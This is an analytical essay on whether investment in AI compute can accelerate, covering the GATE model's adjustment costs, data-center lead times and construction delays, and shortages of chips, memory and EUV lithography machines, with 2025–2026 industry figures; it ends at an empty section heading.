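Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and f₀ is the share it can do at the start. C is the effective compute behind the best system, adjusted upward somewhat if the system is allowed to think longer. C₀ is the value of C at which further automation begins, and T is the value at which AI can do every task. Between C₀ and T, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same share of tasks. If T were 10,000 times C₀ and f₀ were close to zero, each tenfold increase would automate about another 25% of tasks.

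Each step in automation needs far more compute than the one before. It can still be worth taking, because tasks in the model depend on one another. In an example from the paper, unlimited labor on a third of all tasks raises total output only 2.25-fold, because the other two thirds still limit it. As AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, this limit loosens, so the last steps are very valuable.

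An imaginary planner makes all the decisions. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and inference. The planner aims to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over the long run, with later consumption counting for less. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance exactly how much compute full automation takes.

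### The price of hurrying

GATE's planner can't buy unlimited compute at today's prices. The faster the stock of hardware expands, the more each unit costs. Economists call the extra an adjustment cost, and the paper's equation for it is

E = (Q / (χaH)) × [(1 + aIH/Q)^χ − 1]

E is the total the planner must pay for new hardware, and I is what that hardware would cost at the normal price. H is the compute that a dollar buys at that price, and Q is the existing stock of compute. The constant a, which is unrelated to the a in the toy model, is a length of time that determines how soon hurrying becomes expensive. The exponent χ determines how steeply costs then rise.

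The equation gets easier to read if x stands for aIH/Q, the scaled rate of expansion. If a is one year, x = 1 means buying as much compute in a year as the world already has. Dividing the total spending by the normal cost gives the average price per unit, as a multiple of the normal price:

E/I = [(1 + x)^χ − 1] / (χx)

The paper considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + x + x²/3. The average unit then costs about 1.1 times the normal price at an expansion rate of 0.1, 2.3 times at a rate of 1, and 7 times at a rate of 3.

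Raising the rate from 1 to 3 triples the quantity bought, but total spending rises ninefold because the average price also triples. This corresponds to b = 0.5 in the toy model. For growth to accelerate at that value, doubling compute would have to more than quadruple spending.

However, a long boom costs less in GATE than in the toy model. GATE's price depends on the stock's percentage growth rate, so an industry that doubles its stock every year pays the same premium each time, whereas the toy model's price keeps rising with the amount bought. GATE's assumption is reasonable if chipmakers, equipment makers and their skilled workforce also double every year, but it understates the price if they fall behind.

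Average cost also understates what buyers would pay in an open market. At an expansion rate of 3, supplying the last unit costs 16 times the normal price. If all buyers paid that much per unit, suppliers would keep 9 of every 16 dollars as profit, which they could use to build more factories. GATE has no such profits. Its planner uses up the extra resources, and the model has no prices, wages or interest rates to compare with real ones.

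The paper argues that costs are steep because chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production and rely on specialized equipment and materials. These facts support the general shape of the curve but don't determine the values of χ or a, and the paper lists adjustment costs among its highly uncertain inputs.

### A bill for $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, reported that under the standard settings the planner immediately spends about 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. By comparison, the four largest hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026 is less than 1% of world output.

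The figure has some logic behind it. Potlogea and Ho estimate that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would shift much of that to AI. If each year of full automation were worth $50 trillion, spending an extra $25 trillion would pay off if it brought the date forward by more than six months. The planner therefore invests long before AI produces much, whereas Davidson's investors wait until AI has been shown to work on 6% of tasks.

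But a planner who spends this quickly gets poor value for money. According to the introductory post, 10% of world output was about 50 times what the world was then spending on compute, so the 24% that Potlogea and Ho report is about 120 times that spending. If all of it went into hardware, with χ at 3 and an expansion rate that was already 1, it would buy only about 8 times as much compute, because each unit would cost about 14 times as much.

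With the model's standard settings, Potlogea and Ho find that the world economy could grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. "Explosive" growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, requires automating 50–70% of tasks in the model. The model also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

They then added obstacles to see what would bring the numbers down:

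- **Spillovers.** Rivals and customers get much of the benefit of a company's research, so the company does less of it than would be best for everyone. Allowing for this hardly changed initial investment.
- **Investor uncertainty.** In this version, the planner sees a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks. Together with spillovers, this cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.
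- **Labor frictions.** Workers who lose a task to AI can't move to another one, so the tasks that still need people hold back output more. With all three obstacles in place, the economy grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks. Growth still became explosive around the point of full automation.

Uncertainty about reaching complete automation reduced investment much more than spillovers did. One would expect the same of real investors, who don't know whether the next training run will produce a system that can do most jobs. But the test is lenient, because the planner assigns a 50% chance to complete automation. Nobody has shown how much investment GATE would predict if investors thought the chance was 5%, or if they expected to collect only a tenth of the value.

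Epoch AI called the model's immediate 20% investment figure "unrealistic" and attributed such results partly to the assumption that software alone can replace people in every task, when many tasks will also need robots. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason actual investment differs from the model's figure. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or special taxes, or may know something about the economy that the model gets wrong. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the numbers as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns, and warns that some odd results may come from the program failing to find the best plan.

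Even so, Potlogea and Ho think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, setting aside the harm AI might do. The evidence is weak because the model is wrong about what investors do by a factor of about 100. That gap could mean investors are missing a huge opportunity, but it is at least as likely that the model leaves out something they can see. The result does show that steep adjustment costs alone needn't stop a rush if the payoff is large enough and investors are confident of getting it.

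### What GATE's reviewers and authors would change

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, recommended publishing it, and particularly liked its distinction between hardware and software progress. A better algorithm improves every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only those who buy new chips. A company that buys early in a rush is therefore stuck with older hardware but still benefits from later algorithms.

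Golub's main criticism was that GATE represents the relationship between people and AI with a single number that never changes. AI that starts out doing routine work for an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee. The value of automating more tasks could then rise or fall in ways the model can't show. Golub thought this might make many of GATE's general predictions fragile, which is a serious problem because its authors recommend it mainly for those predictions.

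Golub also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other forces that push investment away from the planner's choice. Some of these could make companies build too much. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, for example, firms may overinvest early to improve their chances of becoming the monopolist. GATE includes only spillovers, which lead companies to invest too little. Golub added that society may not want more AI research than companies now do, because companies don't bear all the risks it creates.

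Golub thought some of the equations needed a better defense. The paper doesn't explain why its adjustment costs for ordinary capital take the form they do. It also assumes that a larger model can do a complex task with less inference, although the largest models usually cost the most per token. Both can be true if a large model needs fewer tokens to finish the task, but the paper doesn't spell this out. These points directly affect the loop because they determine how much expansion costs and how much a bigger training run is worth.

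Assuming a single planner also removes most of what makes the real buildout hard to coordinate. In GATE, nobody has to persuade a memory maker to build a factory for customers who might disappear, raise money from lenders who doubt the forecasts, or compete with rivals for the same chips. But the model also leaves out the fear of falling behind a competitor, which can push real companies to invest faster.

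The GATE paper lists electricity, advanced chip manufacturing and infrastructure as limits that the model's adjustment costs may not fully capture. The model's only fixed limit on hardware is based on the heat that computers give off. Reaching it would take 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives, used by chips at their theoretical maximum efficiency. Below that limit, the model's planner can keep adding hardware during a shortage of transformers or memory by paying more.

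The planner also does not have to wait for hardware to be built. Hardware joins the stock as soon as the money is spent, so a factory that takes two years to build appears in the equations as an expensive purchase this year. This may not matter much for small increases in spending, because suppliers can run existing plants harder or take capacity from other products. But it matters a great deal for $25 trillion, most of which would have to go toward building new factories, power plants and data centers.

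## Construction time and investment in stages

Unlike GATE's planner, real companies wait for their hardware, often for years, and must decide how much to order before they know how many customers they will have when it arrives. They build in stages because they are cautious about demand, and each stage may take longer as the systems get bigger. That could slow the investment loop even if money were plentiful.

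### Why companies build in stages

Ordering too much compute can ruin an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against this risk, because the company would go bankrupt if demand fell short. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Amodei would rather lose customers for a while than take that risk. Ordering too little can also hurt a company. When Anthropic ran short and limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

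Building in stages lets a company learn about demand before it commits all the money. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a 50% chance of earning $180 billion and a 50% chance of earning nothing. A company that spends everything at once loses $10 billion on average. Suppose it can instead spend $10 billion first and the other $90 billion only if customers come. Rivals take some of the market while it waits, so success earns only $144 billion. The company still gains $17 billion on average, because failure costs it only $10 billion.

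If the chance of success is 90%, spending everything at once becomes the better choice, earning $62 billion on average compared with about $39 billion for building in stages. Companies that are sure enough of the return, or afraid enough of their rivals, will spend everything at once.

In a 2025 article, Epoch AI argues that investors are far less certain than that. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a cluster a thousand times as large would probably cost at least $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to prefer scaling up roughly tenfold at a time, with a chance to stop after each step.

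The pace then depends on how long each step takes. If a company needs six months to build a system and another six to see how well it sells, three tenfold steps take three years. If building takes two years instead, the three steps take seven and a half years.

### Epoch AI's lead times

Bigger investments run into slower kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates the lead times as follows:

| What has to happen | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
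|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The dollar figures cover the AI company's compute and exclude the building or factory it has to wait for. Compute worth $300 billion might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC made only 1–2 million H100s in 2024, so someone would first have to build new factories.

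The figures are fairly solid for small purchases but involve more guesswork for large projects. Google Cloud takes reservations for chips six hours to three days ahead, and Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. Among large projects, Meta's Hyperion data center has a lead time of four to five years, and large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI still chose estimates near the low end for large projects, partly because a company can open a big site one building at a time.

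Epoch AI concludes from the table that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It applies this to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

The delays add up to five years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps. Each round of 2.2-fold growth is about a third of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so it takes roughly four months longer than the round before. OpenAI needs a little over five rounds, with extra waits of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or 60 months in total.

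The authors think the delay could be shorter or longer than they forecast. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if tests get better at predicting what a model will earn. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and an "AI Manhattan Project" could spend huge sums on speed, though the authors admit they have little evidence on how much time money can buy. Each tenfold step might also add only four months to the lead time, in which case the same calculation gives a delay of less than two years. (They compare the four months with eight, although their main estimate is a year.) The delay could be longer if they have missed bottlenecks such as the time it takes to train enough workers.

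The forecast also applies to a company's whole stock of compute, not to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

### What delay does to growth

A constant delay and a lengthening delay have different effects, which a short equation makes clear. Let C(t) be the stock of compute at time t. Suppose companies order new capacity in proportion to the stock they have, and it arrives T years later. Then

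dC/dt = k × C(t − T)

where k is the capacity that companies order per year for each unit they already have. If the stock grows exponentially at rate g, this becomes

g = k e^(−gT)

The term e^(−gT) is the ratio of the stock when companies placed their orders to the stock when the orders arrive. With k at 1 per year, the results are:

| Delay (T) | g | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
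| None | 1.00 | 2.7× | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.8× | 4.1 years |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.5× | 5.4 years |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 1.4× | 6.6 years |
| 5 years | 0.27 | 1.3× | 8.7 years |

A constant delay slows growth without ending it. With a two-year delay, the stock grows by about half every year for as long as money and materials last. If the delay gets a year longer with every tenfold increase in the stock, the industry moves to lower rows of the table as it grows, so the stock keeps increasing but its growth rate falls toward zero.

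The first year of delay does the most harm, so cutting a lead time from two years to one helps much more than cutting it from five to four.

To make up for the delay and keep growing 2.7-fold a year, companies would have to order more, raising k from 1 to 2.7 with a one-year delay and to 7.4 with a two-year delay. That means ordering for the demand they expect in two years instead of the demand they have now. This is the bet that worries Amodei, so keeping up that growth depends largely on whether other companies are willing to make it.

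### The record since the forecast

OpenAI clearly was willing. Fortune (2025) reported that it had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to building 30 gigawatts of capacity, at a time when its revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant.)

OpenAI's data center capacity has also grown quickly, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips also became more efficient, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year, reaching roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a court that it expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). That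 would be about a threefold increase, whereas growth in the lead-time forecast started at 2.2-fold and then slowed.

The forecast has therefore been too pessimistic so far, at least for OpenAI. One reason is that a leading developer can take over chips that someone else ordered years ago. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. In the lead-time table, companies rent only up to $30 million of compute. Anthropic avoided the construction time, but the deal did not increase the world's supply of compute.

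OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for long. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years.

OpenAI's plans imply that its spending will grow more slowly after 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a company presentation that put spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. If $50 billion of that falls in 2026 and spending then grows at a steady rate, that rate is about 65% a year, compared with roughly 200% in 2026. Money may limit growth as much as construction time does.

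The plan also keeps changing, as one would expect if the company reconsiders after each stage. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion by 2030, which it presented as a more moderate target. Five months later the figure was 43% higher, though it may have covered more kinds of spending.

Contracts are well ahead of construction. By April 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). But The Decoder reports that it had turned down an expansion in Texas, paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway. In September, Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that both companies were looking for sites of 20–30 megawatts to use while builders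 finished the gigawatt ones. After the November elections, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

### How late are the data centers?

Microsoft has plenty of cash but still can't get everything on time. In October, it cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, or about 3%. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* says some contracts to rent chips from other companies had slipped to the second half of the fiscal year, which begins in January 2027. Customers wanted more capacity than Microsoft could supply, but revenue at Azure, its cloud business, still grew 48%. Microsoft got part of the capacity by putting new chips to work sooner after receiving them, cutting that time by about 20% in one quarter in its largest regions.

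IREN, a smaller cloud company building in Texas, was reportedly one of the late suppliers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) says that IREN moved a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027, and attributed this to supplier scheduling and a customer's design revision. CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked IREN for better networking equipment, so Microsoft may have caused some of its own delay. Chips and networks improve so quickly that buyers are often tempted to change their orders halfway through.

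Late projects can also make a company less willing to fund later ones. Now Finance's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出* relays reports that Microsoft left a British project after delays in connecting it to the grid, and that some executives had "buyer's remorse" about deals with smaller cloud companies.

Estimates for the whole industry look much worse. The research firm Sightline Climate found that 26% of the 110 data center projects due in 2025 were late, and Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) adds that another 10% had quietly changed their dates. Sightline expected 30–50% of the projects due in 2026 to be late. According to Latitude Media (2026), developers planned at least 16 gigawatts for 2026 but had started building only 5. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, counts nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, that were once due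 to open in 2026. It now considers about 200 of them, totaling about 10 gigawatts, likely to open that year.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that these counts are full of projects that were never going to open in 2026. Many developers announce a huge site before they have financing, equipment or a grid connection. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts. Over six months, the company's estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for space in other companies' data centers. It also found that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction.

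They are probably right that a canceled announcement often means no loss of real capacity. But a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. As evidence of accuracy, they cite a prediction of how much capacity the cloud company CoreWeave will have at the end of 2026, but in June they could compare it only with CoreWeave's own target.

The investment loop depends on how much capacity opens, and that amount has been rising. A record of nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025, and a Sightline analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat it (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). If only half of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 opened on time, the year's additions would still be about a third larger than in 2025.

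### How much time can haste save?

xAI finished the first Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days partly by converting a warehouse instead of putting up a new building. Colossus 2 needed far more power, and Quartz (2026) reported a target of 12 months for it to reach a gigawatt. Other companies are slower, but Epoch AI (2025) found that they can build a gigawatt site in two years or less.

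The computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is more than threefold growth a year, which suggests that lead times are not yet getting much longer as sites grow.

But these construction times leave out much of the wait, because Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction begins, after the developer has found a site. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years from buying land to delivering a data center. For a company with no site ready, this longer figure is the better guide.

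A company can do much of that waiting in advance. Hyperscalers buy land in many places, work on permits early and order transformers before they put up the buildings. This costs relatively little, because most of the money goes on the equipment inside. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was for short-lived assets, mainly processors. A company can therefore invest in stages, preparing more sites than it expects to need and then buying chips only for the ones it decides to use, which makes the last stage much shorter.

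Building on several sites at once gives a company more capacity, but doesn't make any of it arrive sooner. A company that starts ten data centers today may have all ten in two years, but it won't have the first any sooner than if it had started only one.

Prefabricated parts save time, though usually less than the builder hopes. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The outer building went up very quickly, but late deliveries then added two months, and installing the power and cooling equipment took longer than expected. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the whole job took 10–11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

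Government approval is much harder to speed up. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a huge campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029. The site needs a new gas pipeline, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle replaced the planned gas turbines with cleaner fuel cells. This solved one permit problem, but the campus is still waiting for gas.

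Money also does little to shorten the wait for electrical equipment in the near term. Several large manufacturers have three to four years of orders for their main products. Buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue, and for on-site power systems they commonly put down 10–15% of the price. These payments get one company its equipment sooner by making another wait longer. Manufacturers can shorten the queue for everyone only by expanding their factories, which can take two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

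## Chips, memory and the factories that make them

A finished data center can't be used until its chips arrive. Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, but a chip factory takes two to three years, according to SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026.

### From lithography machine to server

A chip begins as a pattern on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine prints the pattern by shining light through a stencil onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which cost $300–400 million each.

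Logic wafers carry the circuits that do the calculations. Most new AI chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, each of which goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with EUV. TSMC makes these wafers roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Meanwhile, memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers.

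Packaging joins the logic and memory chips about eight weeks before shipment. TSMC's method, CoWoS, puts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them with many short wires. Server makers then mount the packaged chips on circuit boards with ordinary processors, more DRAM and networking parts.

| Step | Who makes it | Concentration | How fast it can expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One supplier | About 70 a year in 2026, just over 100 by 2030 |
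| Advanced logic wafers | Mainly TSMC | TSMC has about 90% | 2–3 years for a new factory |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three suppliers | About 2 years for a new factory |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | High, but other firms can take some of the work | Almost fivefold growth from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 |
| Servers | Many manufacturers | Low | Quickly, if the parts are available |

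### How the bottleneck moved

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of the world's supply of each part goes to four American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It estimates how many chips each company sold, then works out the parts used from the size of the chips and the share that leave the factory working. The four designers can get more of a part by outbidding other customers if they use a tenth of the supply, but if they already use nearly all of it, suppliers have to make more.

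Packaging reached that point first. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC expanded capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) ran short next. The designers' share of it jumped in early 2025, and by the second half of the year they were using nearly all of it. US export controls had just removed Chinese customers, who had been major buyers, but demand still rose because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

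Advanced logic was easier to get because most of it went into phones, computers and networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 12% of it in 2025. That changed when the main families of AI chips converged on TSMC's 3-nanometer process. In the SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, even with its lines running above official capacity in the second half of 2026, because it had no spare cleanroom, the dust-free floor space where the machines stand. Memory makers had also run out of cleanroom, so both logic and memory were now limiting production.

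Each of these bottlenecks has been harder to relieve than the last. TSMC increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold in about the time it takes to build one logic or memory factory. The AI industry can also outbid phone makers for existing factories only once, as Shulman pointed out in 2023. In 3-nanometer logic, it will have taken most of the capacity it can gain this way by the end of 2027.

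### When more money buys higher prices

Memory's share of the four designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The size of the increase is uncertain, because with every cost at the extremes of its plausible range, the share could have been from 42% to 62% at the start and from 54% to 73% at the end. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Part of the extra HBM spending bought more memory for each chip.

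Since then, prices have played a much bigger role. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), an August forecast from a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and projects a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would make the same memory about six times as expensive in 18 months. For 2027, TrendForce expects the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by only 27%.

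Expensive DRAM makes HBM more expensive. A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and the newest generation takes nearly four times. Manufacturers used to accept this because HBM was more profitable. By March 2026, profit margins on ordinary DRAM had caught up, so HBM customers had to pay more to keep manufacturers from using the wafers for ordinary DRAM. TrendForce thinks HBM contract prices could rise another 70–140% in 2027, even though some recent long-term agreements include price ceilings.

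Cloud companies then pay more for the same equipment. As of May, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion, and TrendForce estimated that about $25 billion of that was due to higher component costs. Between May and October, TrendForce raised its estimate of 2026 capital expenditure by nine American and Chinese cloud companies from about $830 billion to $957 billion. Very little of that increase can have paid for extra AI chips in 2026, because the factories were already full and an advanced chip takes months to make.

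TrendForce now expects the nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from its earlier forecast of about $1.3 trillion. The revision partly reflects a higher estimate of 2026 spending, but TrendForce also raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. It gave three main reasons, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026): servers will cost more, shortages are pushing up the price of parts, and some suppliers want customers to pay in advance. These factors raise spending in 2027 without increasing that year's chip supply.

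In the same forecast, shipments of AI servers grow by almost 36% in 2027, while their total value grows by more than 90%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more. That doesn't necessarily make compute more expensive, because the new servers are more powerful. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising the price by 50–100%. Buyers may still get more compute per dollar than the year before, but the memory shortage reduces the improvement.

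TrendForce's August forecast that memory will grow from 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 to 68% in 2027 is harder to believe. If they spend $100 in 2026 and $150 in 2027, spending on memory rises from $47 to $102, and spending on everything else falls from $53 to $48. It would be odd for companies to spend less on processors, buildings and power equipment in a year when they install a third more AI servers. Patel estimated memory's share for 2026 at about 30%, before much of the price increase. Memory's share is clearly growing, but it probably won't reach two thirds in 2027.

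### Orders that pay for factories

High prices also give manufacturers the money and the motive to build more factories. Memory makers were slow to expand because they had lost money in 2023 and stopped building. Patel says demand for memory from AI took about a year to raise prices, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. Construction takes two years, so the new factories won't make much difference until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron bought a factory from a Taiwanese company that made older types of chips.

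Customers can get manufacturers to build sooner by taking on some of the risk. Suppose a memory maker is considering a $20 billion factory but fears that demand will collapse before it opens. If customers pay half the cost in advance, with no refunds, the manufacturer can lose at most $10 billion. It may then build a year earlier than it would have based on forecasts alone.

*Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) puts Google's share at $811 billion. Major customers have also reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. This funding would increase the supply of memory if SK Hynix would not have built the lines without it.

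Other orders mainly determine who gets the existing supply. Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders with TSMC well before Google and Amazon saw how much they would need. Patel, who reconstructed the exchange from supply chain data, says Google asked for more in late 2025 and TSMC replied that it could perhaps supply another 5–10% for 2026.

Even an order that only moves its buyer up the queue gives TSMC evidence of future demand. TSMC had been cautious about expanding, and its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. In 2026 it was on course to break that record easily. Some of the spending that seems to add no chips in 2027 may therefore help to produce more in 2028 and 2029.

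### How fast supply has grown

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. At the current rate, a sixfold increase takes about two years. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July.

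Growth of 2.5-fold still outpaces the growth in spending. If the nine cloud companies spend 2.06 times as much in 2026 as in 2025 and the chips sold provide 2.5 times as much compute, each dollar buys about 20% more compute. Better designs might have been expected to deliver around 30% more, so the shortage seems to have cancelled about a third of the improvement.

In the toy model of the investment loop, b measures how strongly purchases of compute respond to spending. Excluding the 30% design improvement, purchases grew 1.92-fold. That makes b about 0.9, close to the value for an industry that can expand easily. The estimate is crude because capital expenditure includes buildings, prepayments and equipment unrelated to AI, and because the growth rate for chips covers almost three years. Much of that period also came before the big increase in memory prices, when chip designers could still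 take factory capacity from phones. The forecasts for 2027 suggest b is falling.

### The lithography limit

New chip factories will need EUV machines. Patel expects these to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029, based on a count of the machines.

One gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Rubin chips needs about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. At 20 EUV exposures each, the 3-nanometer wafers need 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. An EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 exposures a year. A gigawatt therefore takes about 3.5 machines working for a year.

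Chipmakers already have 250–300 EUV machines. ASML can add about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel thinks that even a very aggressive expansion would raise its output to only a little over 100 a year by 2030. Chipmakers would then have about 700 machines. Making a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes 3.5 machines, so 700 would be enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they were used for nothing else.

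This ceiling is high. OpenAI's Sam Altman has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use only about a quarter of it. But the industry could reach it quickly. If new compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips do about 30% more work per watt each year, roughly as in OpenAI's data centers from 2023 to 2025, the power needed for new chips will grow 1.9-fold a year. Patel estimates that the US will add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At that growth rate, annual additions would reach 200 gigawatts three and a half years later. Patel's starting figure is well above most counts of data centers opening that year, but halving it would delay the date by only about a year.

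ASML can't simply build more machines because they are so complicated. To produce the light, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times. About 18 near-perfect mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes in small numbers, then guide the light to the wafer. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make these mirrors, and ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. A finished machine has to be taken apart, flown to the customer on several planes, put back together and tested, which takes many months.

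Patel also says that ASML and its suppliers haven't tried to expand massively because they don't believe demand will be so high. That part of the limit could disappear if they came to expect more demand, although training specialists and expanding suppliers would still take years. Customers could afford higher prices. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion. If ASML tripled its prices, the data center would cost only about 5% more.

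The memory shortage gives manufacturers extra profits to invest, but Patel says ASML has never raised prices by more than its machines improved. That leaves most of the profit with companies further along the supply chain. An AI company could offer to pay for ASML's expansion directly. Patel suggests offering $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, though he doubts ASML would accept.

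The 200-gigawatt figure is also too low in one respect, because Patel leaves out improvements in the machines' speed to keep the calculation simple. ASML is working to make them faster by raising the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If each machine exposed 50% more wafers by 2030, the ceiling would be 300 gigawatts.

### Ways around the limit

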